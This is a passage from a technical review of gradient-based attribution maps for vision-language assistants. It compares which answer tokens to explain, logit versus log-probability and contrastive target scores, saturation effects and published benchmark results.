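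*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) shows the same pattern in one image caption. It keeps the caption fixed and compares the model's predictions for each token with and without the image. The predictions for many tokens barely changed, and within a sentence, predictions for early tokens depended more on the image than those for later ones. A single caption doesn't show how common the pattern is.

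A map for such a token can still look bright, because the token's logit may change with the image even when its probability doesn't, and normalisation can hide how weak a map is. In one caption from Qwen2-VL-2B, Li and colleagues found that the unprocessed maps for "with" and the full stop were brighter than those for the object words.

When a word is split into several tokens, the first is often the right one to explain. For example, Bousselham and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary splits "suitcase" into "suit" and "case". Their map for "suit" located a pile of suitcases, while their method gave "case" almost no weight because it was predictable from "suit".

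But the first piece can also be the wrong one to explain. If a model writes "blackbird" as "black" and "bird", and the plausible alternative was "blackberry", the two words differ only in the second piece, so that is the one to explain. Fanelli and colleagues noticed this problem and averaged the maps of all pieces instead. They preferred averaging to taking the maximum after informally looking at some examples, where the maximum tended to spread the map too far.

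Judging by the available results, the choice rarely seems to matter much. In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored maps for image captions using either the first piece of each word or an average over its pieces. For two methods on two models, the first piece scored 0.13 to 0.41 points higher on a 100-point plausibility scale. But many words have only one piece, so an average over all words could hide larger differences for long names.

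### Option letters and yes/no answers

An option letter has no visual meaning of its own. If the prompt lists "A. erect" and "B. drooping", the model has to match the image to one of the options and then produce that option's letter. Swapping the options changes the correct letter but not the image. A map for the letter therefore combines evidence about the ears with whatever else affects the choice, including any general bias toward the first option.

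The user can swap the options and compare the map for "A" with the new map for "B". If the model still chooses "erect" but the maps differ greatly, the letters or their order have affected the explanation. Removing the options and explaining the content word is usually simpler, as long as the model gives the same answer. Xing and colleagues turned their multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones in this way.

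Logit-lens maps are especially unsuitable for answer letters. In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens come before the options, so a logit-lens map can't reflect what "A" stands for. A gradient taken at an earlier layer passes through the options, so it can connect the letter to the ears.

"Yes" and "No" have a similar problem because what they affirm or deny is stated in the question. "No" is even harder to explain when the question is whether an object is present, since there may be no object to highlight. A map for "No" might highlight patches that resemble the missing object, patches that rule it out, or very little.

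One-token answers may also need less processing of the image. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed all image tokens after a chosen layer. Performance fell more when the tokens were removed earlier, and the drop was much larger for answers of several tokens than for single-token answers. A model can draw on the image again at each step of a longer answer. Scoring may also explain part of the gap, because a model can guess the right letter without the image but not a whole caption. For a letter or a "Yes", the gradient at the target layer may still have faded already, so it is worth checking.

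### What a whole-answer map adds up

Because the log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, the whole-answer map before the ReLU is exactly the sum of the token maps:

$$M_p\Big(\sum_t y_t\Big) = \sum_t M_p(y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the score of token $t$. This holds with or without gradient averaging. It also means that many weak maps can outweigh a strong one. Suppose "erect" contributes 6 at a patch on the dog's ears, and each of the other six words contributes 2 at the same patch of grass. The total is 6 for the ears and 12 for the grass, so the grass looks twice as important.

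A whole-answer map makes sense for a caption, where the user may want to know what the entire description depended on. When one word decides the answer to a question, the map mostly adds information the user didn't ask for. Several methods therefore try to keep only the visual words of a long answer.

### Choosing tokens with a blurred image

Xing and colleagues select tokens by comparing each one's log-probability with the real image $I$ and a blurred copy $\tilde I$. For answer token $a_t$ and question $Q$, the difference is

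$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, Q) - \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \tilde I, Q)$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before $a_t$. The answer stays fixed, so the blurred image needs only one extra forward pass. The rule keeps every token whose difference exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, except the first token, and the target score is the sum of their log-probabilities:

$$f = \sum_{t > 1,\ \mathrm{LLR}_t > \alpha} \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, Q)$$

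Suppose blurring lowers the probability of "The" from 0.80 to 0.40, of "ears" from 0.97 to 0.96 and of "erect" from 0.90 to 0.30. The differences in log-probability are 0.69, 0.01 and 1.10. "The" and "erect" both exceed a threshold of 0.5, but the rule always drops the first token. If the remaining words change as little as "ears", the target score is the log-probability of "erect" alone.

Dropping the first token avoids maps that explain how a reply opens, but it makes the rule unsuitable for one-word answers such as "Yellow", where it discards the only word. Blurring also leaves broad areas of colour visible, so the rule could miss a colour word when the model can still identify the colour in the blurred image.

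The threshold also discards tokens that become more likely without the image. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) measures the relative change in each token's probability when noise is added to the image, on a scale from −1 to 1, and calls tokens below −0.25 "image-negative". If a model wrongly mentions a fork and "fork" is image-negative, the preceding text probably raised the word's probability while the image lowered it. Someone investigating the error would want to see that token's map, including its negative values.

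Some answers depend so little on the image that no token is worth selecting. When LLaVA-1.5 answered questions from MMVP, a set of questions about images that CLIP confuses, blurring the image lowered the probability of the whole answer by less than 30% in about a quarter of cases. Xing and colleagues therefore tested their maps only on questions where the image clearly mattered to every model, which left 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench.

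They compared three targets using deletion and insertion scores. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's score as pixels disappear, most important first, so lower is better. The insertion score is the corresponding area as pixels return to a blurred image, so higher is better. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with deletion before insertion:

| Target | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
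|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens chosen by the blurred-image rule | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| Whole sentence | 0.403 / 0.784 | 0.286 / 0.906 | 0.409 / 0.967 |
| Keywords from a text-only tool | 0.367 / 0.809 | 0.302 / 0.931 | 0.402 / 0.899 |

The gains are small and mixed. On MMVP, the rule beats keywords by 0.001 and 0.002. It loses to the whole sentence on two of the six measurements. Its clearest advantages are in insertion, where it beats the whole sentence by 0.047 on MMStar and keywords by 0.066 on CV-Bench. Xing and colleagues don't say whether they graded all three targets on the same tokens, which would affect the comparison.

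The maps also came from the paper's own masking method, so the ablation doesn't show whether Grad-CAM would benefit equally. The rule is still an easy way to find candidate tokens, but a user who already knows that "erect" is the word that matters gains little from it.

### Weighting tokens instead of choosing them

DEX-AR, the method that Bousselham and colleagues developed, keeps every token but gives each one a weight. It works with gradients with respect to attention weights, not hidden states. For each answer token, it finds the largest gradient on attention to any visual token and the largest on attention to any text token, across all layers and heads. The weight is the difference, or zero if the text gradient is larger:

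$$\delta_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max g_t^{\text{image}} - \max g_t^{\text{text}}\big)$$

The whole-answer map is the weighted sum of the token maps. Bousselham and colleagues take the largest gradient because an average would favour words for large objects, such as "sky", over words for small ones, such as "tennis ball". A second filter applies the same comparison to each attention head and gives more weight to heads focused on the image.

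The test of both filters on LLaVA-1.5-7B used constructed answers, such as "I see a bus as well as a car as well as a person", in which the filler words were known.

| Filters | Share of the map's energy in the right place |
|---|---|
| Neither | 44.96% |
| Attention heads only | 63.38% |
| Filler words only | 92.50% |
| Both | 95.04% |

The filler-word filter accounts for most of the improvement. The final figure of 95.04% probably reflects success at suppressing filler rather than a close fit to the objects, because the labels built for the constructed answers separate content words from filler. When Bousselham and colleagues compared DEX-AR's maps with ordinary object outlines, only 27.75% of the energy fell inside them for the same model. Fixed phrases such as "as well as" are also easy to recognise as filler, whereas real answers contain words such as "wearing" or "behind", which serve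 the grammar and also describe something visible.

The filter could fail on the question about the dog's ears. That question contains the word "erect", so the model's answer may depend heavily on both the image and the question. If the text gradient is slightly larger than the image gradient, the filter gives the decisive word a weight of zero.

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) weights each token's contribution to the image map by the token's probability times its average relevance to the prompt. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, removing both factors lowered a measure of agreement with human attention from 1.014 to 0.780. Agreement with human attention is a test of plausibility, so this result doesn't show that the weighted map is more faithful.

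Weighting by probability favors the later pieces of words, which are often the most probable tokens in an answer. It also gives less weight to uncertain words. In one of Shen's examples, the model mentioned noodles that weren't in the picture, and GLIMPSE gave the word little weight because the model was unsure of it. This makes the overall map cleaner but hides the error from anyone trying to explain it. Shen keeps function words in the whole-answer map, arguing that their own maps are often clear and meaningful. So these methods differ in whether they include words like "is" and "of" in an explanation.

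A user can also report how much each token depends on the image, without changing the map. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) introduces EAGLE, which finds compact image regions for any chosen tokens and separately estimates the influence of language priors and visual evidence.

### Interference from earlier words

Even the map for a single content word may highlight the wrong object. When Qwen2-VL-2B described a picture with a plate and a fork, Li and colleagues found that the map for "fork" also highlighted areas belonging to "plate", a word the model had written earlier. Their method, Token Activation Map, is designed to subtract this overlap.

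It starts with a logit-lens map $A_i$ for the word to be explained and a similar map $A_k$ for each earlier word in the prompt and answer. Leaving aside a final smoothing step, the corrected map is

$$A'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(A_i - s\sum_k \rho_k A_k\Big)$$

The weights $\rho_k$ add up to 1 and are larger for earlier words that are more closely related to the target. Earlier copies of the target word get a weight of zero. The method sets $s$ so that the subtracted map fits $A_i$ as closely as possible.

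Suppose the map for "fork" has a value of 3 at the fork and 1 at the plate. The only earlier word that counts is "plate", and its map has 1 at the fork and 2 at the plate. The best fit is $s = 1$, so subtracting the map for "plate" leaves 2 at the fork and −1 at the plate, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. This removes the plate from the map but also lowers the value at the fork by a third.

On image captions from Qwen2-VL-2B, subtraction alone raised the score for function words from 51.93 to 69.03, but the score for objects, which measures overlap with their outlines, rose only from 21.23 to 22.41. The function-word score is the share of the image that stays below a brightness threshold in maps for words such as "the" and "and". Using it assumes that these maps should be empty, and any method that darkens them scores higher. In the same comparison, Attention Rollout, which traces attention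 through the layers, scored 96.5 on function words but only 5.74 on objects. Li and colleagues leave prepositions and numbers out of the function-word test because they describe location and quantity.

### Is the overlap an error or a real dependence?

The overlap in Li and colleagues' maps probably arises because the patch vectors mix information about both objects, or because "fork" and "plate" have similar output vectors. It can't arise because the model has already written "plate". The visual tokens come before the answer, so the unsubtracted map for "fork" would be the same if the model had never mentioned a plate.

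Li and colleagues found that related words tend to have similar maps, which fits both this explanation and theirs. But word order does affect what the method subtracts. If the caption named the fork first, the method would subtract the fork's map from the plate's.

Bousselham and colleagues point out a related limit with the example "A gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat", where both occurrences of "cat" begin with the same logit-lens map and only the subtraction can separate them. A Grad-CAM map taken at an earlier layer can differ between the two because the gradient starts from a different position in the answer. The user therefore has to specify which occurrence to explain.

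Liang and colleagues' experiments cast further doubt on the idea that subtraction removes a specific error. They use the same kind of subtraction but give the most weight to the least related earlier words, the opposite of Token Activation Map. On Qwen2-VL-2B, with the same smoothing in every case, they found:

| Earlier words with the most weight | Objects | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 24.82 | 43.34 |
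| All equal | 27.84 | 49.85 |
| Most related | 27.37 | 68.44 |
| Least related | 27.07 | 91.43 |

All three kinds of subtraction help about equally with objects. If the problem were mainly interference from related words, weighting unrelated words most should have helped less. The choice of weights mostly affects how dark the function-word maps become.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier word's map may contain useful evidence when both words refer to the same part of the image. In their full method, subtraction was selective, removing 82.97% of the map's total outside the object's outline, but it also removed 57.72% of the evidence on the object itself.

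A faithfulness test provides some evidence in favour of Token Activation Map. Liang and colleagues fixed the answer text, removed the 30% of pixels that each map ranked highest, and measured how far the log-probability of the object word fell. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the drop was 1.964 for plain logit-lens maps and 2.182 for Token Activation Map. Token Activation Map also smooths its maps, so the larger drop may not be due to subtraction alone.

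With Grad-CAM, overlap with an earlier word's map can reflect a real dependence. The hidden state at "plate" may contain information from the plate's patches, and the model can use that state when it predicts "fork". The gradient includes this route, and subtracting the map for "plate" could remove it. But the image can also lead the model to write "plate", and the written word then makes "fork" more likely. The gradient leaves out this second route because backpropagation treats the words already written as fixed.

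Two recent papers count earlier words as contributors to a generated word instead of subtracting their effect. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows image evidence to a chosen word both directly and through the tokens generated in between. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) divides a generated word's score among video, audio, the prompt and the previously generated text.

The right map depends on what the user wants to know. Subtraction can help locate the fork, but a user who wants to know why the model wrote "fork" should test whether the plate mattered before removing it from the map. One test is to cover the plate in the image, keep the word "plate" in the answer, and compute the score for "fork" again. If the score falls, the plate's pixels affected the prediction even with the word "plate" in the text. If the score stays the same but falls when another word replaces "plate"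 in the text, the prediction depended on the word the model had already written.

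## Should the logit, the log-probability or a difference be differentiated?

A logit map shows which patches raise the score of one answer token. A log-probability map shows which patches raise that score more than they raise the scores of other tokens the model might have produced. A logit-difference map shows which patches raise it more than they raise the score of one chosen alternative. The most important patch can differ between these maps, even at the same target layer.

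### How the gradients are related

Write $t$ for the answer token, $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ for its probability. The log-probability is $z_t - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_v p_v\, \nabla z_v$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including $t$ itself. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the gradient of the answer's logit minus the probability-weighted mean of all the logit gradients. Taking the answer's own term out of the sum gives

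$$\nabla \log p_t = (1-p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{v\neq t} q_v\, \nabla z_v\Big), \qquad q_v = \frac{p_v}{1-p_t}$$

The weights $q_v$ are the competitors' shares of the remaining probability, and they add up to 1. The expression in brackets is the exact gradient of another score, the margin of the answer over its competitors:

$$m_t = z_t - \log\sum_{v\neq t} e^{z_v} = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Statisticians call this quantity the log-odds. For the probability itself, the chain rule gives

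$$\nabla p_t = p_t\,\nabla\log p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla m_t$$

For a single token, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the margin differ only by a positive factor that is the same at every patch. This factor passes unchanged through the averaging of gradients and the ReLU, and normalisation then removes it, so all three scores give the same normalised map. The logit generally gives a different map.

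*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) compared maps from the classifier VGG19. For Grad-CAM, the probability and the log-probability gave maps with barely visible differences, as the formula predicts. The two scores gave different maps for RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of images between a baseline and the real image. The probability changes along that series, so the factor relating the two scores' gradients differs from image to image.

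Averaging over noisy copies of the image, as LLaVA-CAM does, breaks the equivalence in the same way. Suppose "yellow" has a probability of 0.99 in one copy and 0.50 in another, and the margin is equally sensitive in both. If the score is the log-probability, the second copy counts 50 times as much as the first. If the score is the probability, it counts about 25 times as much.

### Three patches and three tokens

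Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A ("dog"), B ("wolf") and C ("table"), with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A patch's contribution to a logit is its value in the map of that logit before the ReLU. Patch 1, the animal's body, contributes 2.0 to the logit of A, 1.9 to that of B and 0 to that of C. Patch 2, a collar, contributes 1.0, −0.5 and 0. Patch 3 contributes 1.0 to all three logits.

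For patch 1, the probability-weighted mean is $0.90 \times 2.0 + 0.09 \times 1.9 = 1.971$, so its value in the log-probability map is $2.0 - 1.971 = 0.029$. The other values follow in the same way:

| Target score | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Log-probability of A | 0.029 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Margin of A over its competitors | 0.29 | 1.45 | 0 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
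| Logit of A minus logit of C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Switching the score from the logit to the log-probability moves the brightest patch from the body to the collar. Both maps are correct. The body raises the score for "dog" the most, but it raises the score for "wolf" almost as much, so it does little to decide between them. The log-probability map resembles the map of A minus B because B has nine tenths of the remaining probability.

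Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proved the corresponding result for whole maps. With $M(s)$ for the map of a score $s$ before the ReLU,

$$M(p_t) = p_t\sum_{v\neq t} p_v\,\big(M(z_t) - M(z_v)\big)$$

This holds with or without gradient averaging. It fails if a ReLU is applied to each channel, because the map is then no longer a linear function of the gradient. Cai illustrates the formula with a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The Grad-CAM map for the logit of "tiger cat" in the classifier ResNet-18 also highlighted the boxer, while the map for the probability did not. If the boxer's patches raise both logits, subtracting the map for "boxer" removes those patches.

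### Adding the same amount to every logit

Patch 3 has a value of 1.0 in the logit map but has no effect on the answer. Raising all logits by the same amount $c$ multiplies every $e^{z_v}$ by $e^c$, which cancels in the softmax. The probabilities stay the same, and so does the model's behaviour under greedy decoding and sampling. This is true even if $c$ depends on the image, but then the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla z_v$ to $\nabla z_v + \nabla c$, and the logit map changes with it. The extra term cancels in the gradients of the log-probability, the margin and any difference between two logits.

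In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas changed VGG19 so that its Grad-CAM maps became misleading. They took the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied it by ten, and added the result to every logit. The output probabilities stayed exactly the same. In their examples, which included a football and a dog, the maps computed from logits moved to the top left corner, while the maps computed from probabilities did not change.

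They made this change deliberately, and they don't show that ordinary training produces anything so extreme. But they point out that training would not correct it. The usual loss depends only on the probabilities, so its gradient with respect to the common amount is zero. Two models could therefore give identical answers but have different logit maps.

The output layer of an assistant leaves the same freedom. In LLaVA-1.5, adding one vector $d$ to every token's output vector raises every logit by $d \cdot \hat h_N$, where $\hat h_N$ is the normalised final state, and changes no probability. A user can remove this arbitrary part by subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary:

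$$z_t - \frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V} z_v$$

where $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary. In the three-token example, this centred logit gives the patches values of 0.70, 0.83 and 0. With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the average mostly reflects words that have nothing to do with the question, so evidence that "dog" and "wolf" share would largely survive. Mapping the average logit on its own shows how much of the original map it accounted for.

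### The case for the logit

The main reason to prefer the logit is that its map keeps evidence the answer shares with other words. Someone who wants to know where the model found support for "dog" would expect the animal's body to be bright, even though the body also supports "wolf". The log-probability map dims the body because that region does little to favor one word over the other.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave an early argument for using the logit, the class score before the softmax. They generated images that maximised a classifier's logit for a chosen class. An optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of other classes, so they used the logit to keep the image focused on the class itself. They also tried maximising the probability, but the results were not visually prominent.

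That argument is about generating images, although Simonyan and colleagues also used the unnormalised score for their heatmaps. It applies only partly to heatmaps. An optimiser that can change every pixel may find strange ways to suppress other classes, but a heatmap describes a fixed, real image. If a collar in that image makes "wolf" less likely, that is part of why the model answered "dog", and it would be odd to leave it out of an explanation of the choice.

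Near-synonyms are a stronger reason not to differentiate the log-probability. Suppose an assistant gives "couch" a probability of 0.60, "sofa" 0.35 and "bench" 0.05. A patch of the seat contributes 3 to the logits of both "couch" and "sofa", and an armrest contributes 0.5 to "couch" alone. In the log-probability map for "couch", the armrest has a value of 0.20 and the seat only 0.15, because the map mostly reflects the choice between two words for the same thing.

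The user can fix this by treating the synonyms as one answer. For a set $S$ of acceptable tokens, the margin becomes

$$m_S = \log\sum_{v\in S} e^{z_v} - \log\sum_{v\notin S} e^{z_v}$$

With "couch" and "sofa" in the set, the seat has a value of 3 and the armrest about 0.32. The same method works for spellings with separate vocabulary entries, such as "Yes" and "yes". It requires the user to look at the most probable tokens before choosing the score.

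### When the model is almost certain

The logit also avoids saturation. As $p_t$ approaches 1, the factor $1-p_t$ shrinks the gradients of the log-probability and the probability towards zero. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability greater than $1-10^{-15}$. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not.

For a single token, this matters only because of rounding. In exact arithmetic, normalisation would restore the map however faint it was. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same happens above about 0.99999997.

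The result isn't always a blank map. If $p_t$ has rounded to 1, software that computes $1-p_t$ from it gets exactly zero, but it may still store the competitors' tiny probabilities accurately. The answer's own gradient then drops out while those of the competitors remain. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and the patches contribute the same amounts as before:

| Log-probability map of A | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
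|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.00029 | 0.00145 | 0 |
| With $1-p_A$ rounded to zero | −0.00171 | 0.00045 | −0.001 |

The body of the dog now seems to count against "dog", and patch 3 has a negative value although it has no effect. The map would still look ordinary after normalisation. These errors depend on the implementation, since some software converts the numbers to 32 bits before computing the softmax.

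Computing the margin directly from the logits avoids the problem. The user converts the logits to 32-bit precision, takes the log-sum-exp of all of them except the answer token's, and subtracts the result from the answer token's logit. The gradient of this score has no factor of $1-p_t$, so it stays at a normal size however certain the model is. After normalisation, the map is the same as the log-probability would give in exact arithmetic.

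Saturation also makes the raw size of a log-probability map misleading. Suppose the margin of an answer is 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.99995, and one patch contributes 9 of it. In the log-probability map, that patch has a value of only 0.0004. If removing the patch lowered the margin to 1, the log-probability would fall by 0.31, more than 700 times as much. The map underestimates the effect because it measures the slope where the curve is almost flat. A faint log-probability map can therefore mean either that the answer hardly depended on the image or that the image made the model very confident. The raw values of the margin map distinguish these cases better, though they still rely on a linear approximation through the layers.

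Sampling settings can cause artificial saturation. Some decoding methods keep only the most probable tokens and set the probability of the rest to zero. If such a filter kept the smallest set of tokens with at least 90% of the probability, only A would remain in the original example, so its probability would become 1 and its gradient zero. Temperature divides the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the normalised logit map but does change the competitors' shares and therefore the log-probability map. The target score should come from the logits before either step.

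### Adding the logit and the log-probability

Cai proposes to combine the strengths of the two scores by adding them, and calls the result ReST:

$$U = z_t + \log p_t$$

In the three-token example, ReST gives the patches values of about 2.03, 1.15 and 1.0. These are close to the values in the logit map, because the log-probability part is small when the model is confident. Patch 3 stays visible because the logit in the sum still contains any amount common to all the tokens' logits. ReST solves vanishing gradients but still has the problem that Lerma and Lucas demonstrated with VGG19.

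Cai tested the three scores on ResNet-18, using the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. One measure, the average drop, is how much of the class's probability is lost when the image is multiplied by its heatmap, so lower is better. Another is the drop when the image is multiplied by the inverse of the heatmap, which darkens the highlighted regions, so higher is better.

| Target score | Drop with the highlighted regions kept (%) | Drop with the highlighted regions removed (%) | Total brightness of the map |
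|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 30.20 | 42.20 | 27.58 |
| Probability | 32.55 | 38.89 | 28.87 |
| ReST | 18.71 | 51.90 | 38.68 |

ReST has the best result on both tests, but its maps are also much brighter overall. A brighter map keeps more of the image in the first test and removes more of it in the second, so at least part of the advantage may come from coverage. (The ReST row also matches, digit for digit, the one that Cai gives elsewhere for a different method, ShapleyCAM. Grad-CAM's own figures with ReST are almost the same, at 18.73 and 51.89.)

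The comparison between the logit and the probability is easier to interpret because their maps are about equally bright. The logit did slightly better on both tests, even though the tests measure probability. Saturation is a possible reason.

Other results on classifiers suggest the opposite. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods based on class activation mapping did better with probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits. Lerma and Lucas had recommended almost the reverse. They favoured post-softmax scores in general, but thought that Grad-CAM might do better with logits because its gradients can vanish. Because the evidence is divided, the user's question is a better basis for choosing a score than these rankings.

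### Sums over several tokens

The probability and the log-probability stop being interchangeable when the target is a sum over several answer tokens. With $i$ for the position in the answer, the gradients are

$$\nabla\sum_i \log p_i = \sum_i (1-p_i)\,\nabla m_i, \qquad \nabla\sum_i p_i = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla m_i$$

Each token now has its own factor, and normalising the total can't remove it. These are the weights on the margin of a single token:

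| Probability of the token | In a sum of log-probabilities | In a sum of probabilities | In a sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1 |

A sum of log-probabilities gives the most weight to the tokens the model was least sure of. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 answers "The man is wearing a yellow shirt". It gives "yellow" a probability of 0.98 but "wearing" only 0.50, because it could also have written "in". The margin of "wearing" then counts 25 times as much as that of "yellow". A choice of phrasing therefore dominates the map, although the model was nearly certain of the colour because the image showed it clearly.

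A sum of probabilities gives the most weight to tokens with probabilities near 0.50 and little to those at either extreme. A sum of logits avoids this weighting but includes any amount that a position adds equally to all its logits. A sum of margins counts every token equally and removes these shared amounts, so it suits a user who has already decided which tokens to include.

These weights affect published methods differently. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether LLaVA-CAM sums probabilities or logits. Summing probabilities would make a confident content word almost disappear from the map, while summing logits would not. Xing and colleagues sum log-probabilities, but they adjust their mask over many steps instead of relying on one gradient at the original image. As the mask covers the evidence for a word, the word's probability falls and its weight rises, so a word that starts out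 saturated can still influence the result. This would not happen if Grad-CAM used the same score, because it takes its gradient only at the original image, where the model is most confident.

### Contrasting the answer with a chosen alternative

A difference between two logits explains why the model preferred one token to another. The logarithm of the softmax denominator is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

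$$\log p_t - \log p_f = z_t - z_f$$

where $f$ is the alternative, which the literature calls the foil. It therefore makes no difference whether the user subtracts logits or log-probabilities. The difference has no saturation factor and ignores any amount common to all logits.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this idea to text-only language models. Given the words "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". An ordinary explanation, which multiplied each input word's gradient by its embedding, typically gave the most weight to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" followed, but not why the verb was "barking". Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlighted "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlighted "stop".

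They then tested contrastive explanations on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where a grammatical rule identifies the earlier word that should decide between them. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 types of sentence, contrastive explanations generally matched the deciding word better than ordinary ones, for both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. For most methods, this advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. The ordinary explanations did not always beat random scores.

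Contrastive explanations also made people significantly better at predicting which of two words GPT-2 would choose. This is good evidence that contrasts are more informative for language models, where one prediction involves both grammatical and semantic choices, but it doesn't show how well they work for image patches. The grammatical test is also limited because it assumes that the model relies on the word that the rule identifies.

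For an assistant, a good foil is an answer that the model could plausibly have given. In the question about the dog's ears, contrasting "erect" with "drooping" should cancel much of the evidence that the picture shows a dog with ears, and leave what distinguishes the two positions. Contrasting "erect" with "purple" would leave most of that evidence in place. Likewise, in the three-token example, A minus B makes the collar brightest, while A minus C makes the body brightest.

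If LLaVA-1.5 says that the man's shirt is yellow, the difference between the scores for "yellow" and "red" should highlight the patches that favour yellow. Those patches might include both the shirt and the yellow SUV, in which case changing the foil won't separate them. Whether the map separates them depends on the target layer and on whether the user averages the gradients.

The two tokens must also be candidates for the same position, after the same words. For "blackbird" and "blackberry", the user would compare the second pieces. If the alternatives have several tokens each, the user can run both answers through the model and subtract their total log-probabilities. The terms for the shared opening cancel. After the answers diverge, the logits come from different contexts and the softmax denominators no longer cancel, so the user needs log-probabilities there rather than raw logits. In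 LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens' hidden states are the same in both runs, so subtracting the two maps before the ReLU is valid.

When several alternatives are plausible, the choice of a single foil can be arbitrary. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), which developed its method for text classifiers, left combinations of foils to future work. The gradient of the margin already combines foils, because it contrasts the answer with all the other tokens at once and weights each by its share of the remaining probability. For a yes-or-no question, "Yes" and "No" usually hold nearly all the probability, so the margin and the difference give almost the same map.

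### Logits from intermediate layers

The scores so far all come from the model's final output. Bousselham and colleagues use a different kind of score in DEX-AR. At each layer $l$, they apply the output layer to the hidden state at the last position, as the logit lens does, and differentiate the resulting logit of the answer token:

$$z_t^{(l)} = w_t \cdot h_N^{l}$$

DEX-AR differentiates the logit from each layer with respect to that layer's attention weights, so the gradient passes through only one layer. Each layer's logit measures how strongly the hidden state at that depth already favours the word. The paper's Grad-CAM baseline differentiates the final logit instead.

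The comparison of the two kinds of logit within DEX-AR used photographs from Pascal VOC, a dataset with outlined objects. Each map's score is its highest intersection over union with the outlined objects across 20 thresholds, given as a percentage.

| Model | Intermediate logits | Final logit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.34 | 33.05 |
| BakLLaVA | 35.85 | 32.87 |
| PaliGemma | 23.55 | 22.85 |
| Florence-2 | 32.48 | 26.91 |

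Intermediate logits did better on all four models, although the gain for PaliGemma was small. They also did better when Bousselham and colleagues left out the ReLU on the gradients, by 7.02 points on LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.07 on PaliGemma. These results concern gradients with respect to attention weights, not the hidden states that Grad-CAM uses. They also measure plausibility, so they don't show that the maps are closer to what the final answer depended on.

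Using an intermediate logit for Grad-CAM calls for caution because it leaves out everything that happens after its layer. Suppose image content first moves to the words of the question and reaches the last position only in block 15. A logit read after block 10 would have no gradient with respect to that content, even if the final answer depended on it entirely. The map would be blank or would show only content that had reached the last position by block 10.

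Reading the logit after block 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B would include the transfer in block 15, and the approximation would not have to cover the last 12 blocks. The map would then explain the prediction after block 20, which may still favour a different word from the final answer. The user can check this by comparing the top token at that layer with the one the model produced. As with final logits, an amount shared by every token's logit can change the map. Subtracting a foil's logit at the same layer removes that amount.

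## Which choices do the published tests favour?

The published tests don't favour any particular target layer or target score, because each paper uses one setting for Grad-CAM and compares it with other methods. Grad-CAM's rank depends heavily on the assistant, the data and the measure. The newest methods usually beat it. It does better than raw attention (a map of how strongly the answer positions attend to each visual token) in some tests and worse in others.

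### What each paper calls Grad-CAM

Four papers compare Grad-CAM with other methods on assistants and report its scores. They don't all test the same thing.

| Comparison | Assistants | Target layer | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, 2025 | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision, Cambrian | Not stated | Not stated |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2-VL-2B and six others | Final state of the language model | Logit of one token |
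| Shen, 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | "Final layer" | One per response token, type not stated; maps averaged |
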